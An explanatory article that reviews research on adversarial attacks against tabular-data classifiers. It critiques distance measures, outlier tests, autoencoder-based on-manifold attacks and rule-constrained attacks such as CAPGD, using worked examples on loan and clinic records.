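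PGD's random start would produce such fractions. Nearly all one-hot columns are 0, and attack software normally clips values to between 0 and 1. A random shift downwards therefore has no effect, while one upwards leaves a fraction, so about half the columns change. As on the loan form, these shifts remain in columns that the model ignores. FGSM has no random start, and its near-zero rate on the neural networks suggests that they returned no gradient for the categories. A network that looks up each category in a table would behave this way. On logistic regression, which does return a gradient, FGSM and BIM changed 40 to 52 per cent of the categorical columns, again about half.

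### A distance of 4.42 where the limit is 3.07

On the Adult dataset, Carlini-Wagner stayed closest to the original records by l2, with average distances of 0.00 to 0.13 depending on the model, followed by DeepFool at 0.30 to 0.41. The bounded attacks mostly fell between 0.64 and 1.96, but PGD reached 2.25 on FTTransformer and 4.42 on one other model. He and colleagues conclude that PGD's iterative search is effective but moves records farther from the originals.

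The largest figure can't be right if the budget was 0.3. As with FGSM in the 2024 study, the l2 distance can't exceed the budget times the square root of the number of columns. For Adult, which has 105 columns, the limit is 0.3 × √105, or 3.07. No single record can exceed that limit, so the average can't either.

Nor is this the only such result. Six of the distances that the two versions discuss exceed the limit for a budget of 0.3, and the preprint's appendix, which lists the budget for each setting, offers an explanation:

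| Dataset | Model | Attack | Average l2 | Limit at 0.3 | Budget in the appendix | Limit at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | MLP | PGD | 4.42 | 3.07 | 1 | 10.25 |
| COMPAS | FTTransformer | PGD | 3.14 | 2.28 | 1 | 7.62 |
| Breast Cancer | FTTransformer | PGD | 2.11 | 1.64 | 1 | 5.48 |
| White wine | Logistic regression | PGD | 1.33 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.66 |
| phoneme | Logistic regression | PGD | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.24 |
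| phoneme | TabTransformer | FGSM | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.24 |

All six fit the individual budgets. Other distances are too small for 0.3. On Higgs, the bounded attacks moved records by only 0.19 to 0.25, although an attack that shifts 80 per cent of 28 columns by 0.3 would produce a distance of about 1.4. The published distances therefore appear to come from the individual budgets, although both versions describe 0.3 as the common setting for the comparison. (The appendix has its own loose end: 0.07 does not appear in either version's list of tested budgets.)

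The row for Adult follows the preprint, which attributes the 4.42 to the MLP. The journal version attributes it to logistic regression, for which the preprint's appendix lists a budget of 0.3. The result is impossible at that budget, so either the journal version names the wrong model or it used a larger budget for logistic regression than the preprint did.

A rough calculation favours the MLP. With a budget of 1, a random start moves about half of the 99 categorical columns upwards, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average square of these amounts is 1/3, so the columns add 99 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 16.5 to the sum of squares, which alone would give a distance of √16.5 = 4.06. To reach 4.42, the six numerical features need to add about 3 to the sum, which is plausible when each can move across its whole range. If so, roughly five sixths of the squared distance is random noise in columns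 that the model ignores.

The budgets also undermine some of the comparisons between attacks. He and colleagues single out eight large distances for PGD, but in seven of those cases PGD had a larger budget than FGSM, according to the appendix. On Breast Cancer with FTTransformer, PGD's distance of 2.11 was six times BIM's 0.34. PGD's budget was ten times BIM's, yet they attribute the difference in distance to the way PGD searches.

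Comparisons between models have the same problem. On house_16H, the bounded attacks moved records by 0.91 to 0.95 on logistic regression and TabTransformer, where the budget was 0.3, and by 0.29 to 0.36 on the MLP and FTTransformer, where it was 0.1. The gap partly reflects the models, since attack success levelled off at a smaller budget on the second pair. But the experimenters tested no budget between 0.1 and 0.3, so much of the threefold difference in distance comes from the spacing of the budgets they chose.

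### When the distance is zero

According to the preprint, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 0 per cent of the features on the phoneme dataset with logistic regression, and its average distance was 0. The model gives an unchanged record the same answer as before, so the attack had no effect. The preprint nevertheless presents this distance as proof of how well the attack finds small changes.

An attack that changes nothing could still have a respectable success rate. The journal version defines adversarial examples only for records the model classifies correctly, but it lists the whole test set as the records to attack. If it counts successes as the 2024 study did, this attack's success rate would equal the model's original error rate, 29 per cent on phoneme and 36 per cent on Higgs.

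Other near-zero distances are suspect too. The preprint's appendix lists a budget of 0.01 for Carlini-Wagner on two of the four models for the Adult dataset. If that number caps the l2 distance, the attack's lead over DeepFool on those models reflects the cap, which barely allowed it to change the inputs.

As in the 2024 study, the average distance also covers the records on which the attack failed. Suppose two attacks each try to change the model's answer on 100 records that it classified correctly, and leave a record untouched when they fail:

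| | Records with a changed answer | Average l2 on those records | Average l2 on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Attack B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Attack B appears more than three times as close to the originals, although it needed larger changes when it succeeded. Averaging only over successes would rank the attacks correctly in this example, but it can also mislead, because a weak attack succeeds mainly on the records that are easiest to move across the decision boundary.

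A fairer summary gives the share of the 100 records whose answer changed within each distance, such as 0.1 or 0.2. Records on which the attack failed stay in the total but don't count as changed at any distance. Attack A would have a finite median distance, while attack B would have none because it failed on more than half the records.

### A distance that follows the data

The Mahalanobis distance compares each change with the way the features vary together in the data. It can therefore penalise a mismatch like the one in the 2024 study, where a patient's body mass index rose steeply but her skin-fold thickness barely changed.

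Suppose that researchers standardise the two measurements, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Patients with a high body mass index then nearly always have a thick skin fold. For a change of a in one feature and b in the other, the Mahalanobis distance is:

√((a² + b² − 2 × 0.9 × a × b) / (1 − 0.9²))

One attack raises both measurements by one standard deviation, a change of (+1, +1). Another raises the first and lowers the second, a change of (+1, −1). Both have an l2 size of √2, or 1.41. Their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

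- (+1, +1): √((2 − 1.8)/0.19) = 1.03
- (+1, −1): √((2 + 1.8)/0.19) = 4.47

The reason is that the records vary much more in one direction than in the other. Along the line on which both measurements rise together, their standard deviation is 1.38, so a step of 1.41 is ordinary. Across that line it is only 0.316, so the same step is more than four standard deviations. With many features, the formula is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

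Researchers can use this distance to test for outliers. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution in all directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a genuine record from the centre of the data follows a chi-squared distribution, which depends only on the number of features. The researcher chooses what share of genuine records to flag by mistake, say 5 per cent, which determines the threshold. For two features, the threshold at 5 per cent is a squared distance of 5.99, or a distance of 2.45. The outlier rate is the share of altered records beyond the threshold.

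This reasoning requires the distance from the altered record to the centre. The journal version defines deviation that way, but its formula for the outlier rate, like the preprint's, uses the distance from the altered record to its own original. The two can disagree in either direction, as two patients with the same pair of measurements illustrate:

| Original | Change | Altered record | Altered record to original | Altered record to centre |
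|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (+1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| (2, 2) | (+1, +1) | (3, 3) | 1.03 | 3.08 |

With a threshold of 2.45, the printed formula flags the first patient, whose altered record is no more unusual than the original, but not the second, whose measurements have moved to the far edge of the data. The chi-squared threshold also doesn't suit a difference between two records, because the squared distance between two unrelated genuine records is on average twice that between a genuine record and the centre. With two features, about 22 per cent of such pairs would exceed 5.99. With 105 features, nearly all pairs would exceed the corresponding threshold of about 130, so an attacker who replaced one genuine application with another would almost always produce an "outlier".

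The results for jm1 suggest that He and colleagues did not use the formula they printed to calculate outlier rates. With logistic regression, Carlini-Wagner changed 0 per cent of the 21 features. Even if that figure was rounded down from 0.5 per cent, the attack changed at most about one record in ten. Under the printed formula, an unchanged record is at a distance of 0 from its original and can never count as an outlier, so the outlier rate should be about 10 per cent at most. But the lowest rate for Carlini-Wagner on jm1, across all four models, was 16 per cent. The software probably measured the distance to the centre, which is the definition in the journal version.

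If it did, at least a third of the flagged records in that setting were ones that the attack had left alone. The outlier rates therefore need a baseline, the share of unaltered records that fail the same test. These are the rates in the preprint for four of the datasets, with ranges across the four models:

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
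| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| jm1 | 100% | 16–78% | 52–83% |

The bounded attacks clearly push most records far from the bulk of the data, whatever the baseline rate of outliers. The lower rates are harder to interpret. If 14 per cent of the genuine Adult records are outliers, an attack with a rate of 14 per cent has added none. On Breast Cancer, even Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool had rates of 67 to 93 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the records there form a tight cluster. Correlation would have the same effect, because the dataset includes the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and a small change to one is enough to make it inconsistent with the others.

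This test works poorly on categorical features. Within one categorical feature, a record's squared distance from the centre is 1/p − 1, where p is the share of records in the same category, and the other columns can only add to it. If one person in 200 comes from a certain country, the country feature alone adds 199 to that person's squared distance. This exceeds the 5 per cent threshold for Adult's 105 columns, so the test would flag every honest applicant from that country.

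Another difficulty is that the covariance matrix has no inverse, because the one-hot columns of a feature always add up to 1 in genuine data. Programmers can either ignore the direction in which the data never vary or add a tiny artificial variance to every column. Suppose an attack turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0), which adds up to 1.6. With the first method, the impossible total doesn't affect the distance, while the second can make the distance enormous. Two researchers using different methods could therefore report very different outlier rates for the same altered records without either making a mistake.

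### Does tabular data have a standard measure?

He and colleagues combine l2, the share of changed columns, the outlier rate and sensitivity (the change relative to each feature's spread) into a single imperceptibility score. It is the harmonic mean of the four after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and lower is better:

score = 4 / (1/l2 + 1/share changed + 1/outlier rate + 1/sensitivity)

The harmonic mean is pulled towards low values, which the preprint says is meant to make a weakness on any one measure count. But low scores are the good ones here, so one good score can hide weaknesses on the other measures. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 on l2, changes 90 per cent of the columns, turns every record into an outlier and scores 0.01 on sensitivity. Its overall score is 0.04. An attack that scores 0.1 on all four measures gets 0.1 overall and ranks as more noticeable. An ordinary average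 would give the two attacks 0.70 and 0.10.

The rescaling also changed between versions. The preprint takes the logarithm of one plus each value, while the journal version uses min-max scaling for l2 and sensitivity. Under min-max scaling, an attack's score depends on which other attacks it is compared with. The smallest distance also becomes exactly 0, which makes the whole score 0, so an attack that did nothing would be rated ideal.

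In the preprint, He and colleagues compare the attacks on both this score and the success rate. DeepFool does best, and Carlini-Wagner's results split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The ranking agrees with the l2 distances but adds little independent support because the score is flawed.

Other researchers have not settled on a measure either. In their preprint, He and colleagues compare six earlier papers on tabular attacks. They list three as using l2, with two different encodings for the categories; the others used l1, a cost function, or plain and weighted norms with the categories removed. He and colleagues suggest that Gower's distance might suit mixed data better. *TabularBench*, a separate benchmark, covers more than 200 models in finance, healthcare and security. It compares how well models and defences withstand one combined attack, so it doesn't show how to rank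 attacks by how noticeable they are.

More recent work relies less on the size of the change. In *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026) propose a framework based on coherence and consistency. They argue that an altered record must respect the dependencies among its features to pass for a genuine one. By that criterion, the mismatch between the patient's measurements matters more than how far either one moved.

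Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, also see a need for new measures of imperceptibility for tables. They study backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered records in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. To use gradients to change categories as well as numbers, they replace each category with a number based on how common it is. A category with c records becomes (m − c)/(m − 1), where m is the count of the most common category, which therefore becomes 0.

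This encoding keeps models about as accurate as one-hot encoding does, but it can easily produce odd distances between categories. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants include 600 employees, 250 self-employed people, 75 retired people and 75 unemployed people. The encoding assigns 0 to employees, 0.58 to the self-employed, and 0.88 to both of the other groups. Tajalli and colleagues break ties with a small offset, in this case 0.01. A switch from employee to self-employed then measures 0.58, while a switch from unemployed to retired measures 0.01, a tenth of the distance for adding 20,000 to an applicant's income. Yet a loan officer who asked for a pension statement would immediately discover that the applicant wasn't retired.

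## Staying close to the data instead of the original record

An officer who has only the altered application can't measure how far it moved. They can compare it with other people's applications, and a record that has barely moved may look like nobody else's. Suppose a clinic's data contain heights from 150 to 200 centimetres and weights from 40 to 140 kilograms, and an attacker considers two ways of altering one patient's record:

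| | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | Body mass index | Scaled l2 from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 185 | 65 | 19.0 | |
| Lower weight only | 185 | 50 | 14.6 | 0.15 |
| New height and weight | 160 | 60 | 23.4 | 0.50 |

A height of 185 centimetres and a weight of 50 kilograms are both common, but hardly any adult has both. The second alteration moves the record more than three times as far, but the resulting record describes an ordinary adult.

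The data manifold is the region that genuine records occupy. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to keep altered records in that region.

### A code that keeps height and weight together

The attack uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a list of numbers, its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from the code. A very simple decoder for the clinic might use a code with a single number, z:

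- height = 170 + 8z
- weight = 70 + 12z

Setting the code z to 1 gives a person who is 178 centimetres tall and weighs 82 kilograms, and setting it to −1 gives one who is 162 centimetres tall and weighs 58 kilograms. No value of z gives 185 centimetres and 50 kilograms, so an attacker who changes z instead of the measurements can't produce that record.

The word "variational" refers to how the networks learn. The encoder gives each record an average code and a spread around it. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the record from a code drawn at random from that spread, so neighbouring codes come to represent similar records.

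Categories and numbers enter the encoder separately. An embedding layer replaces each category with a short list of numbers that the network learns, so the categories are not all 1.41 apart, as they are in one-hot columns. Other layers process the numerical features, and shared layers then combine everything into a code of 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder computes a probability for each category and picks the most likely one. An altered loan form therefore always has exactly one employment status, rather than the fractions that attacks on one-hot columns leave.

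Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

squared error of the numbers + error on the categories + β × (departure of the codes from a standard bell curve) + error in predicting the label from the code

The first term is a squared l2 norm, which measures how far the rebuilt numbers are from the original ones. The last term separates the classes in the space of codes, which should make it easier for an attack to find a route from one class to the other.

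### The norm moves into the code

To attack a record, the software encodes it as z and looks for a shift d in the code. At each step it decodes z + d, gives the resulting record to the model under attack, and adjusts d to reduce this sum:

λ × max(score of the true class − highest score of any other class, 0) + ‖d‖²

He and colleagues adapted this objective from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but their squared l2 norm, ‖d‖², measures the shift in the code instead of the change to the record. λ weights the term for fooling the model, whereas in LowProFool it weighted the penalty for a perceptible change. In one test on Adult, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 raised the success rate from 52 to 67 per cent and the average size of the shift from 0.45 to 0.85.

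The same distance between codes can produce different changes in the form, depending on the decoder and the starting point. In the clinic's decoder, a shift of 0.5 changes the height by 4 centimetres and the weight by 6 kilograms, which is a scaled l2 distance of 0.1 wherever the patient starts. In a neural network, the effect varies with the starting point. The same shift might do almost nothing to one applicant and change another's occupation and marital status. The objective also doesn't prevent changes to features such as sex or race.

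### Fewer outliers on most datasets

He and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. Adult, German Credit and Electricity appeared in the earlier comparisons. Phishing describes websites by 86 features, PenDigits contains pen coordinates for handwritten digits, and Covertype describes patches of forest. The models were a small neural network, a TabTransformer and a soft decision tree, whose branches give probabilities so that the attacks can use its gradient.

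They compared it with FGSM and PGD on the features themselves and with two other attacks on the code. One of these was PGD again. The other, DeltaZ, rescales the numbers in the code and works only when there are two classes. For each attack, they report the share of records that fooled the model and also passed an outlier test, which they call the in-distribution success rate. These are the results against the small neural network, in per cent:

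| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: fooled model and passed test | Autoencoder attack: success | Autoencoder attack: outliers | Autoencoder attack: fooled model and passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 94.6 | 100 | 0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German Credit | 98.7 | 78.0 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 59.6 | 0 | 59.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
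| PenDigits | 77.0 | 0 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
| Covertype | 92.4 | 100 | 0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

The outlier rates appear to cover only the successful attacks. On Adult, the rate of 16.5 per cent matches 42 of the 255 successes, while no whole number of the 500 records attacked would give that figure.

Across the three models and six datasets, the autoencoder attack beat both FGSM and PGD on the combined measure in 14 of 18 cases. Three of the four exceptions were on German Credit, where PGD reached 70.4 per cent against the neural network, compared with 9.4 per cent for the autoencoder attack. On Electricity and PenDigits, FGSM and PGD had outlier rates of at most 0.5 per cent, while the autoencoder attack's were between 2.2 and 8.6 per cent. This contradicts He and colleagues' claim that attacks through the autoencoder produce fewer outliers on all datasets.

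PGD on the code used the same autoencoder as the new attack, yet 79.4 per cent of its successful records on Adult were outliers, about as many as for FGSM. Evidently, changing the code and then decoding it doesn't keep a record among the genuine ones if the code can move too far. PGD may shift every number in the code up to its budget, while the new attack's l2 penalty grows with the size of the change, so the penalty probably accounts for much of the improvement.

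He and colleagues don't report the l2 distance between the original and altered records. For the neural network on Adult, they give an average l1 distance of 4.45 over 12 features, with the numerical ones measured in standard deviations. The l2 distance can't exceed l1 or fall below l1/√12, so its average must lie between 1.28 and 4.45. They don't give the same figures for FGSM and PGD, so the results don't show which attack moved the records further.

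The altered Adult records differed from the originals in 4.66 of the 12 features on average. He and colleagues tried to lower this count. A smooth approximation of l0 didn't help, and undoing unnecessary changes afterwards worked for only one combination of model and dataset. Adding an l1 penalty cut the l1 distance to 2.55 and the success rate from 51 to 29 per cent, but the attack still changed 4.55 features on average. Each number in the code affects several features, which helps keep them consistent but makes it hard to change just one.

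### A record can change before the attack begins

The decoder rebuilds the whole record, including the parts the attacker has no reason to touch. The clinic's decoder can't represent the tall, thin patient exactly. Its closest output by scaled l2, produced by a code of 1.05, has a height of 178.4 centimetres and a weight of 82.6 kilograms. This adds more than 17 kilograms to the patient's recorded weight, a scaled l2 change of 0.22, while the attack's penalty is still zero.

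On German Credit, the autoencoder reconstructed only 74 per cent of the categorical values correctly. With 11 categorical features, that means almost three wrong values in a typical record before any attack. The numerical features were off by nearly half a standard deviation. He et al. attribute these errors to the dataset having only 1,000 records, too few to train the networks well. On Adult, which has about 30,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed 98.6 per cent of the categorical values correctly.

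Different generative models can also learn different versions of the same data. He and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce records that a second network can't tell from real ones, and it recovered only 11.6 per cent of the categories in Adult. More generally, *Harpoon* (2026), which introduces a method for generating tables, notes that earlier theories of the manifold were developed for images. They assume continuous data and flat surfaces, and both assumptions may fail for tables that mix numbers and categories.

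### The outlier test can miss a strange record

He and colleagues apply the Mahalanobis distance to the codes instead of the features. A record altered by an attack such as FGSM must therefore first go through the encoder, and this step can hide what is strange about the record. In the clinic's model, the closest code for the altered record of 185 centimetres and 50 kilograms is 0.6. That is nearer the average of 0 than the original patient's 1.05, so the test would rate the altered record as more ordinary than the original.

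Rebuilding the record would expose the problem, because a code of 0.6 gives 174.8 centimetres and 77.2 kilograms, which is 27 kilograms more than the recorded weight. Researchers use this gap in counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have produced a different decision. According to *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025), one earlier method keeps such suggestions close to the data by minimising the l2 distance between each suggested record and its reconstruction. This Euclidean distance does not involve the applicant's original record.

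The threshold in the outlier test may also be too lenient. The printed formula compares the Mahalanobis distance with a limit meant for its square. With eight numbers in the code, the limit is 15.5 when it should be 3.9, and with 16 it is 26.3 when it should be 5.1. The software may not contain this error, but the results on Electricity are consistent with it. A correct test would flag about 5 per cent of untouched records if their codes followed a bell curve, but the test used flagged none of FGSM's 298 successes.

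*TabAttackBench* applied its outlier test to the features and found that at least 60 per cent of the Electricity records altered by FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers. The choice of test may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differed and the budgets may not be comparable. The paper describes its budget of 0.5 as half of each feature's range, but on standardised features it would be only half a standard deviation.

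The journal version, *Crafting imperceptible on-manifold adversarial attacks for tabular data*, published in January 2026, makes a narrower claim than the preprint. Its abstract replaces "imperceptible adversarial examples" with "statistically consistent" ones. The new wording fits the evidence better because no person read the records, though the title still calls the attacks imperceptible.

### Coherence and consistency

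The framework of Itzhakev and colleagues also compares altered records with genuine ones, but with separate detectors that are not used to create the attack. They call a record coherent when its values fit together, as body mass index must fit height and weight. They use "consistency" more loosely, to mean either agreement between related features or whether the model reaches its answer for the usual reasons.

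To keep records coherent during an attack, they train a regression model for each feature that depends on others and use it to predict a new value for that feature whenever the attack changes the record. They needed this only for the intensive-care data, where it covered two diagnostic codes and two blood-pressure readings. The method suits relationships that the attacker knows exist but can't calculate exactly. It can't handle circular dependencies between features.

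One way to measure coherence is to train a separate detector on the genuine records of each class. If the model approves an altered loan application, the detector for that class compares it with genuine approved applications. A single detector trained on all applications might miss one that looks normal overall but odd among approved applications.

They used two detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. The isolation forest splits the data at random until each record is alone, and flags records that took few splits to isolate. The autoencoder flags records whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average. It wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of genuine records, and the researchers set the isolation forest to the same rate.

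The second measure uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the features. Itzhakev and colleagues flag a record if any feature's contribution falls outside the range found in genuine training records of the predicted class. For example, if income contributes between −0.2 and 0.3 to an approval in those records, a contribution of 0.5 is anomalous.

The experiments tested four tree-based models on each of three subjects: hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and the quality of video transmissions. Two of the seven attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, repeatedly query the target model. The other five use a substitute neural network to develop the altered record, then submit it to the target once. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only records that the models had classified correctly and assessed only the successful attacks, so failed attacks didn't lower the averages.

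The isolation forest flagged every record from the Boundary attack on the Twitter data. On the intensive-care data, it flagged 95 to 97 per cent of the Boundary attack's records but only 20 to 30 per cent of HopSkipJump's. When a substitute-model attack on the intensive-care data picked features at random, the isolation forest flagged 50 to 65 per cent of its records, compared with less than 30 per cent when the attack picked features that were important for the prediction.

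On the video data, records with smaller l2 distances were not always harder to detect. Against two of the four models, the Boundary attack moved records a shorter distance than the substitute-model attacks did. Yet the detectors flagged up to about a quarter of the Boundary attack's records and almost none from the substitute-model attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues also found that the autoencoder flagged some records with very small l2 distances. They conclude that a low l2 distance may not make a tabular record hard to distinguish from genuine ones.

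The detectors also gave different results from one another. For the Boundary attack on the Twitter data, the isolation forest caught all the altered records, while the autoencoder caught half, all from the same class. A record can therefore be close to the data by one detector's measure and an obvious anomaly by that of another detector trained on the same people's data.

One substitute-model attack on the video data produced anomalous SHAP contributions in 90.3 per cent of records, although both detectors classed the records' values as normal. A defender could use these contributions to catch attacks, but they wouldn't be visible to a person reading the record.

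Comparing contributions with those of genuine records in the predicted class usually caught more attacks than comparing them with those of all genuine records. For one model on the video data, it raised detection of HopSkipJump from 0 to 87.6 per cent. The class-specific test should never catch fewer attacks, because the range for all records contains the range for each class. Yet it caught fewer in 9 of the 84 published comparisons, and in one of these detection fell from 17 per cent to 0. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

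Itzhakev and colleagues chose detectors because they consider expert review neither objective nor practical at scale. Their detection rates therefore apply to automated checks. An isolation forest may miss a contradiction that a nurse would spot, or flag the genuine record of an unusual patient whom the nurse knows well.

### When the earlier record is still on file

An altered record can pass every test of closeness to the data and still look wrong when compared with the original. The patient whose height was changed to 160 centimetres looks ordinary to someone who hasn't seen the earlier record, but a nurse who opens last year's file will see that an adult has lost 25 centimetres. Banks also keep earlier applications, so a returning applicant has to match both the general population and their own past answers. When earlier records are available, distance from the original helps measure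 how noticeable a change is, at least for features that rarely change.

AURORA, the testing tool that Silva and colleagues developed, relies on the distance between the altered record and the original. If an attack's typical record lies at one and a half times the tool's threshold, AURORA counts only 55 per cent of the attack's measured success, even if its records look ordinary. This penalty suits a check against an earlier file better than a first application, where the officer has no earlier record to compare.

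More recent work tries to make the change itself believable. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that standard attacks often produce changes that are "statistically likely yet semantically inconsistent". It attributes this partly to methods that ignore which of two features depends on the other.

The clinic's decoder has this fault. Lowering its code from 1 to 0 reduces the weight from 82 to 70 kilograms, but also the height from 178 to 170 centimetres. Both records look normal because taller people tend to weigh more, but losing weight doesn't make anyone shorter. The 2026 attack builds such one-way dependencies into its search. In the clinic's data, changing the height would then change the expected weight, but not the reverse.

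## Impossible records: adding validity rules to a distance limit

Some features of a record follow from others by arithmetic. A lender calculates the monthly payment on a standard loan from the amount P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of payments n:

monthly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A loan of 10,000 at 12 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a month, costs 332 a month over 36 months. Suppose that amounts in the lender's data run from 0 to 40,000, yearly rates from 5 to 30 per cent and monthly payments from 0 to 1,600, and that every loan lasts either 36 or 60 months. A credit model refuses the loan because the payment is too high for the applicant's income, so an attacker looks for a way to lower it. After min-max scaling, four options have these sizes:

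| | Amount | Yearly rate | Months | Monthly payment | Scaled l2 | Do the numbers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 12% | 36 | 332 | | Yes |
| Change the payment only | 10,000 | 12% | 36 | 252 | 0.050 | No |
| Change the amount and payment | 7,587 | 12% | 36 | 252 | 0.078 | Yes |
| Change the amount, rate and payment | 8,000 | 8.4% | 36 | 252 | 0.160 | Yes |
| Change the term and payment | 10,000 | 12% | 60 | 222 | 1.002 | Yes |

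The smallest change is the only one that produces an impossible record. Thirty-six payments of 252 add up to 9,072, which is less than the borrower received. Even an interest-free loan would cost 278 a month. The consistent changes are larger because they also alter the amount, the rate or the term. Asking for a longer loan is an ordinary request, but its distance is twenty times that of the impossible change because the term has only two values, so switching between them covers its whole range.

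A stricter limit on l2 doesn't help, because at a limit of 0.06 the impossible record is the only one of the four that passes. Some researchers therefore keep the distance limit and add rules that every altered record must obey.

### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule:

- Immutability: the attacker cannot change certain features. In their loan data, which come from Lending Club, these are the 19 features that the company controls.
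- Boundaries: a feature stays within a range, such as the smallest and largest values in the training data.
- Type: a feature takes only whole numbers, or only values from a fixed list.
- Feature relationships: certain features have to agree with each other, as the payment has to agree with the amount, rate and term.

An altered record x + δ is acceptable only if the l2 size of δ is within the budget and the record obeys every rule. A relationship rule would have excluded the 18-year-old defendant whom DeepFool left in the over-45 group. In Ballet and colleagues' credit card data, an immutability rule would have prevented LowProFool from altering bills and payments, which the bank keeps in its own files.

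Some rules compare the altered record with the original. In a dataset of internet traffic, for instance, one rule is that the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections. An analyst who sees only the altered record couldn't notice a breach of that rule, because the rule describes what an attacker can do.

The same three researchers built *TabularBench* on five datasets with rules of this kind:

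| Dataset | What the model detects | Features | Relationship rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Borrowers who will not repay | 28 | 9 |
| Phishing | Fraudulent web addresses | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive care | Patients who will not survive | 186 | 31 |
| Internet traffic | Connections made by hijacked computers | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | Malicious programs | 24,222 | 7 |

Many of the rules are simple. In the phishing data, the hostname can't be longer than the whole web address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. The loan rules are harder to satisfy because most of them, including the payment formula, are non-linear.

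### Penalties and repairs

Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), adapts PGD to such rules. Instead of increasing only the model's error, it tries to increase this quantity:

model's error − (penalty for rule 1 + penalty for rule 2 + …)

A penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. For the payment rule, the penalty could be the gap between the recorded payment and the payment from the formula. This gap is 80 for the impossible loan. An earlier attack, CPGD, used these penalties, but it rarely found a valid record that fooled the model.

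CAPGD also repairs the record after every step. If a rule defines a feature as a formula of other features, the repair recalculates that feature from the formula. If the attack has lowered only the payment, the repair resets it to 332, which undoes the step. If the attack has lowered the amount to 7,587, the repair sets the payment to the matching value of 252.

The repair works only for rules that determine a value exactly. A limit on the length of a host name leaves many valid lengths, so the attack has to rely on the penalty. This probably explains why switching the repair off affected some datasets more than others in tests by Simonetto and colleagues. On the loan data, the attack was clearly weaker without the repair. A model called TabNet classified 30.4 per cent of the records correctly under attack, compared with 6.3 per cent when the repair was on. On the phishing and intensive-care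 data, the repair made almost no difference.

A repair can also push a record over the distance limit, because CAPGD brings the record back within the budget before repairing it. Suppose the budget is 0.07. Lowering the loan amount to 7,587 changes the record by a distance of 0.060, but filling in the new payment raises the distance to 0.078. The software therefore checks each finished record again and counts an attack as successful only if the record obeys every rule, the model misclassifies it and its distance is within the budget.

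CAPGD is fast but often fails. The combined attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA, a slower genetic algorithm, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA combines and mutates a population of altered records over 100 generations, selecting those that come closest to fooling the model, stay near the original and break few rules. The combination is useful because the two methods succeed on different records. In a comparison of these two attacks and a third, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MOEVA succeeded on 953.

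LowProFool, which has no rules about how features must relate to each other, succeeded on three records across four datasets and five models, where success means fooling the model without breaking a rule. CAPGD succeeded on those three and on thousands of others. This result is little evidence for or against weighting features by importance, because it doesn't separate records that failed to fool the model from records that fooled it but broke a rule.

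### What a budget of 0.5 allows

Both studies set the l2 budget at 0.5 for every dataset. The budget must apply to rescaled features, since in the original units an applicant could change the loan amount by only half a dollar.

If each column is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the budget allows a large change to a single number. On the loan form used earlier, an applicant with an income of 60,000 could claim 160,000 and change nothing else. The record might obey every rule, but if the applicant is a cashier, that income is the kind of entry LendingClub's staff look for. The rules exclude impossible records, but many possible records are still odd enough to attract attention.

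The same budget is very tight for categories. Simonetto and colleagues chose l2 because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. But their loan data use one-hot encoding, so switching category has an l2 size of 1.41, almost three times the budget. Unless the software shrinks those columns, no attack within the budget can change a category. Such an attack also couldn't extend the example loan from 36 to 60 months. The budget would allow an applicant to invent 100,000 of income but not to lie about the purpose of the loan, which an officer may have no way of checking.

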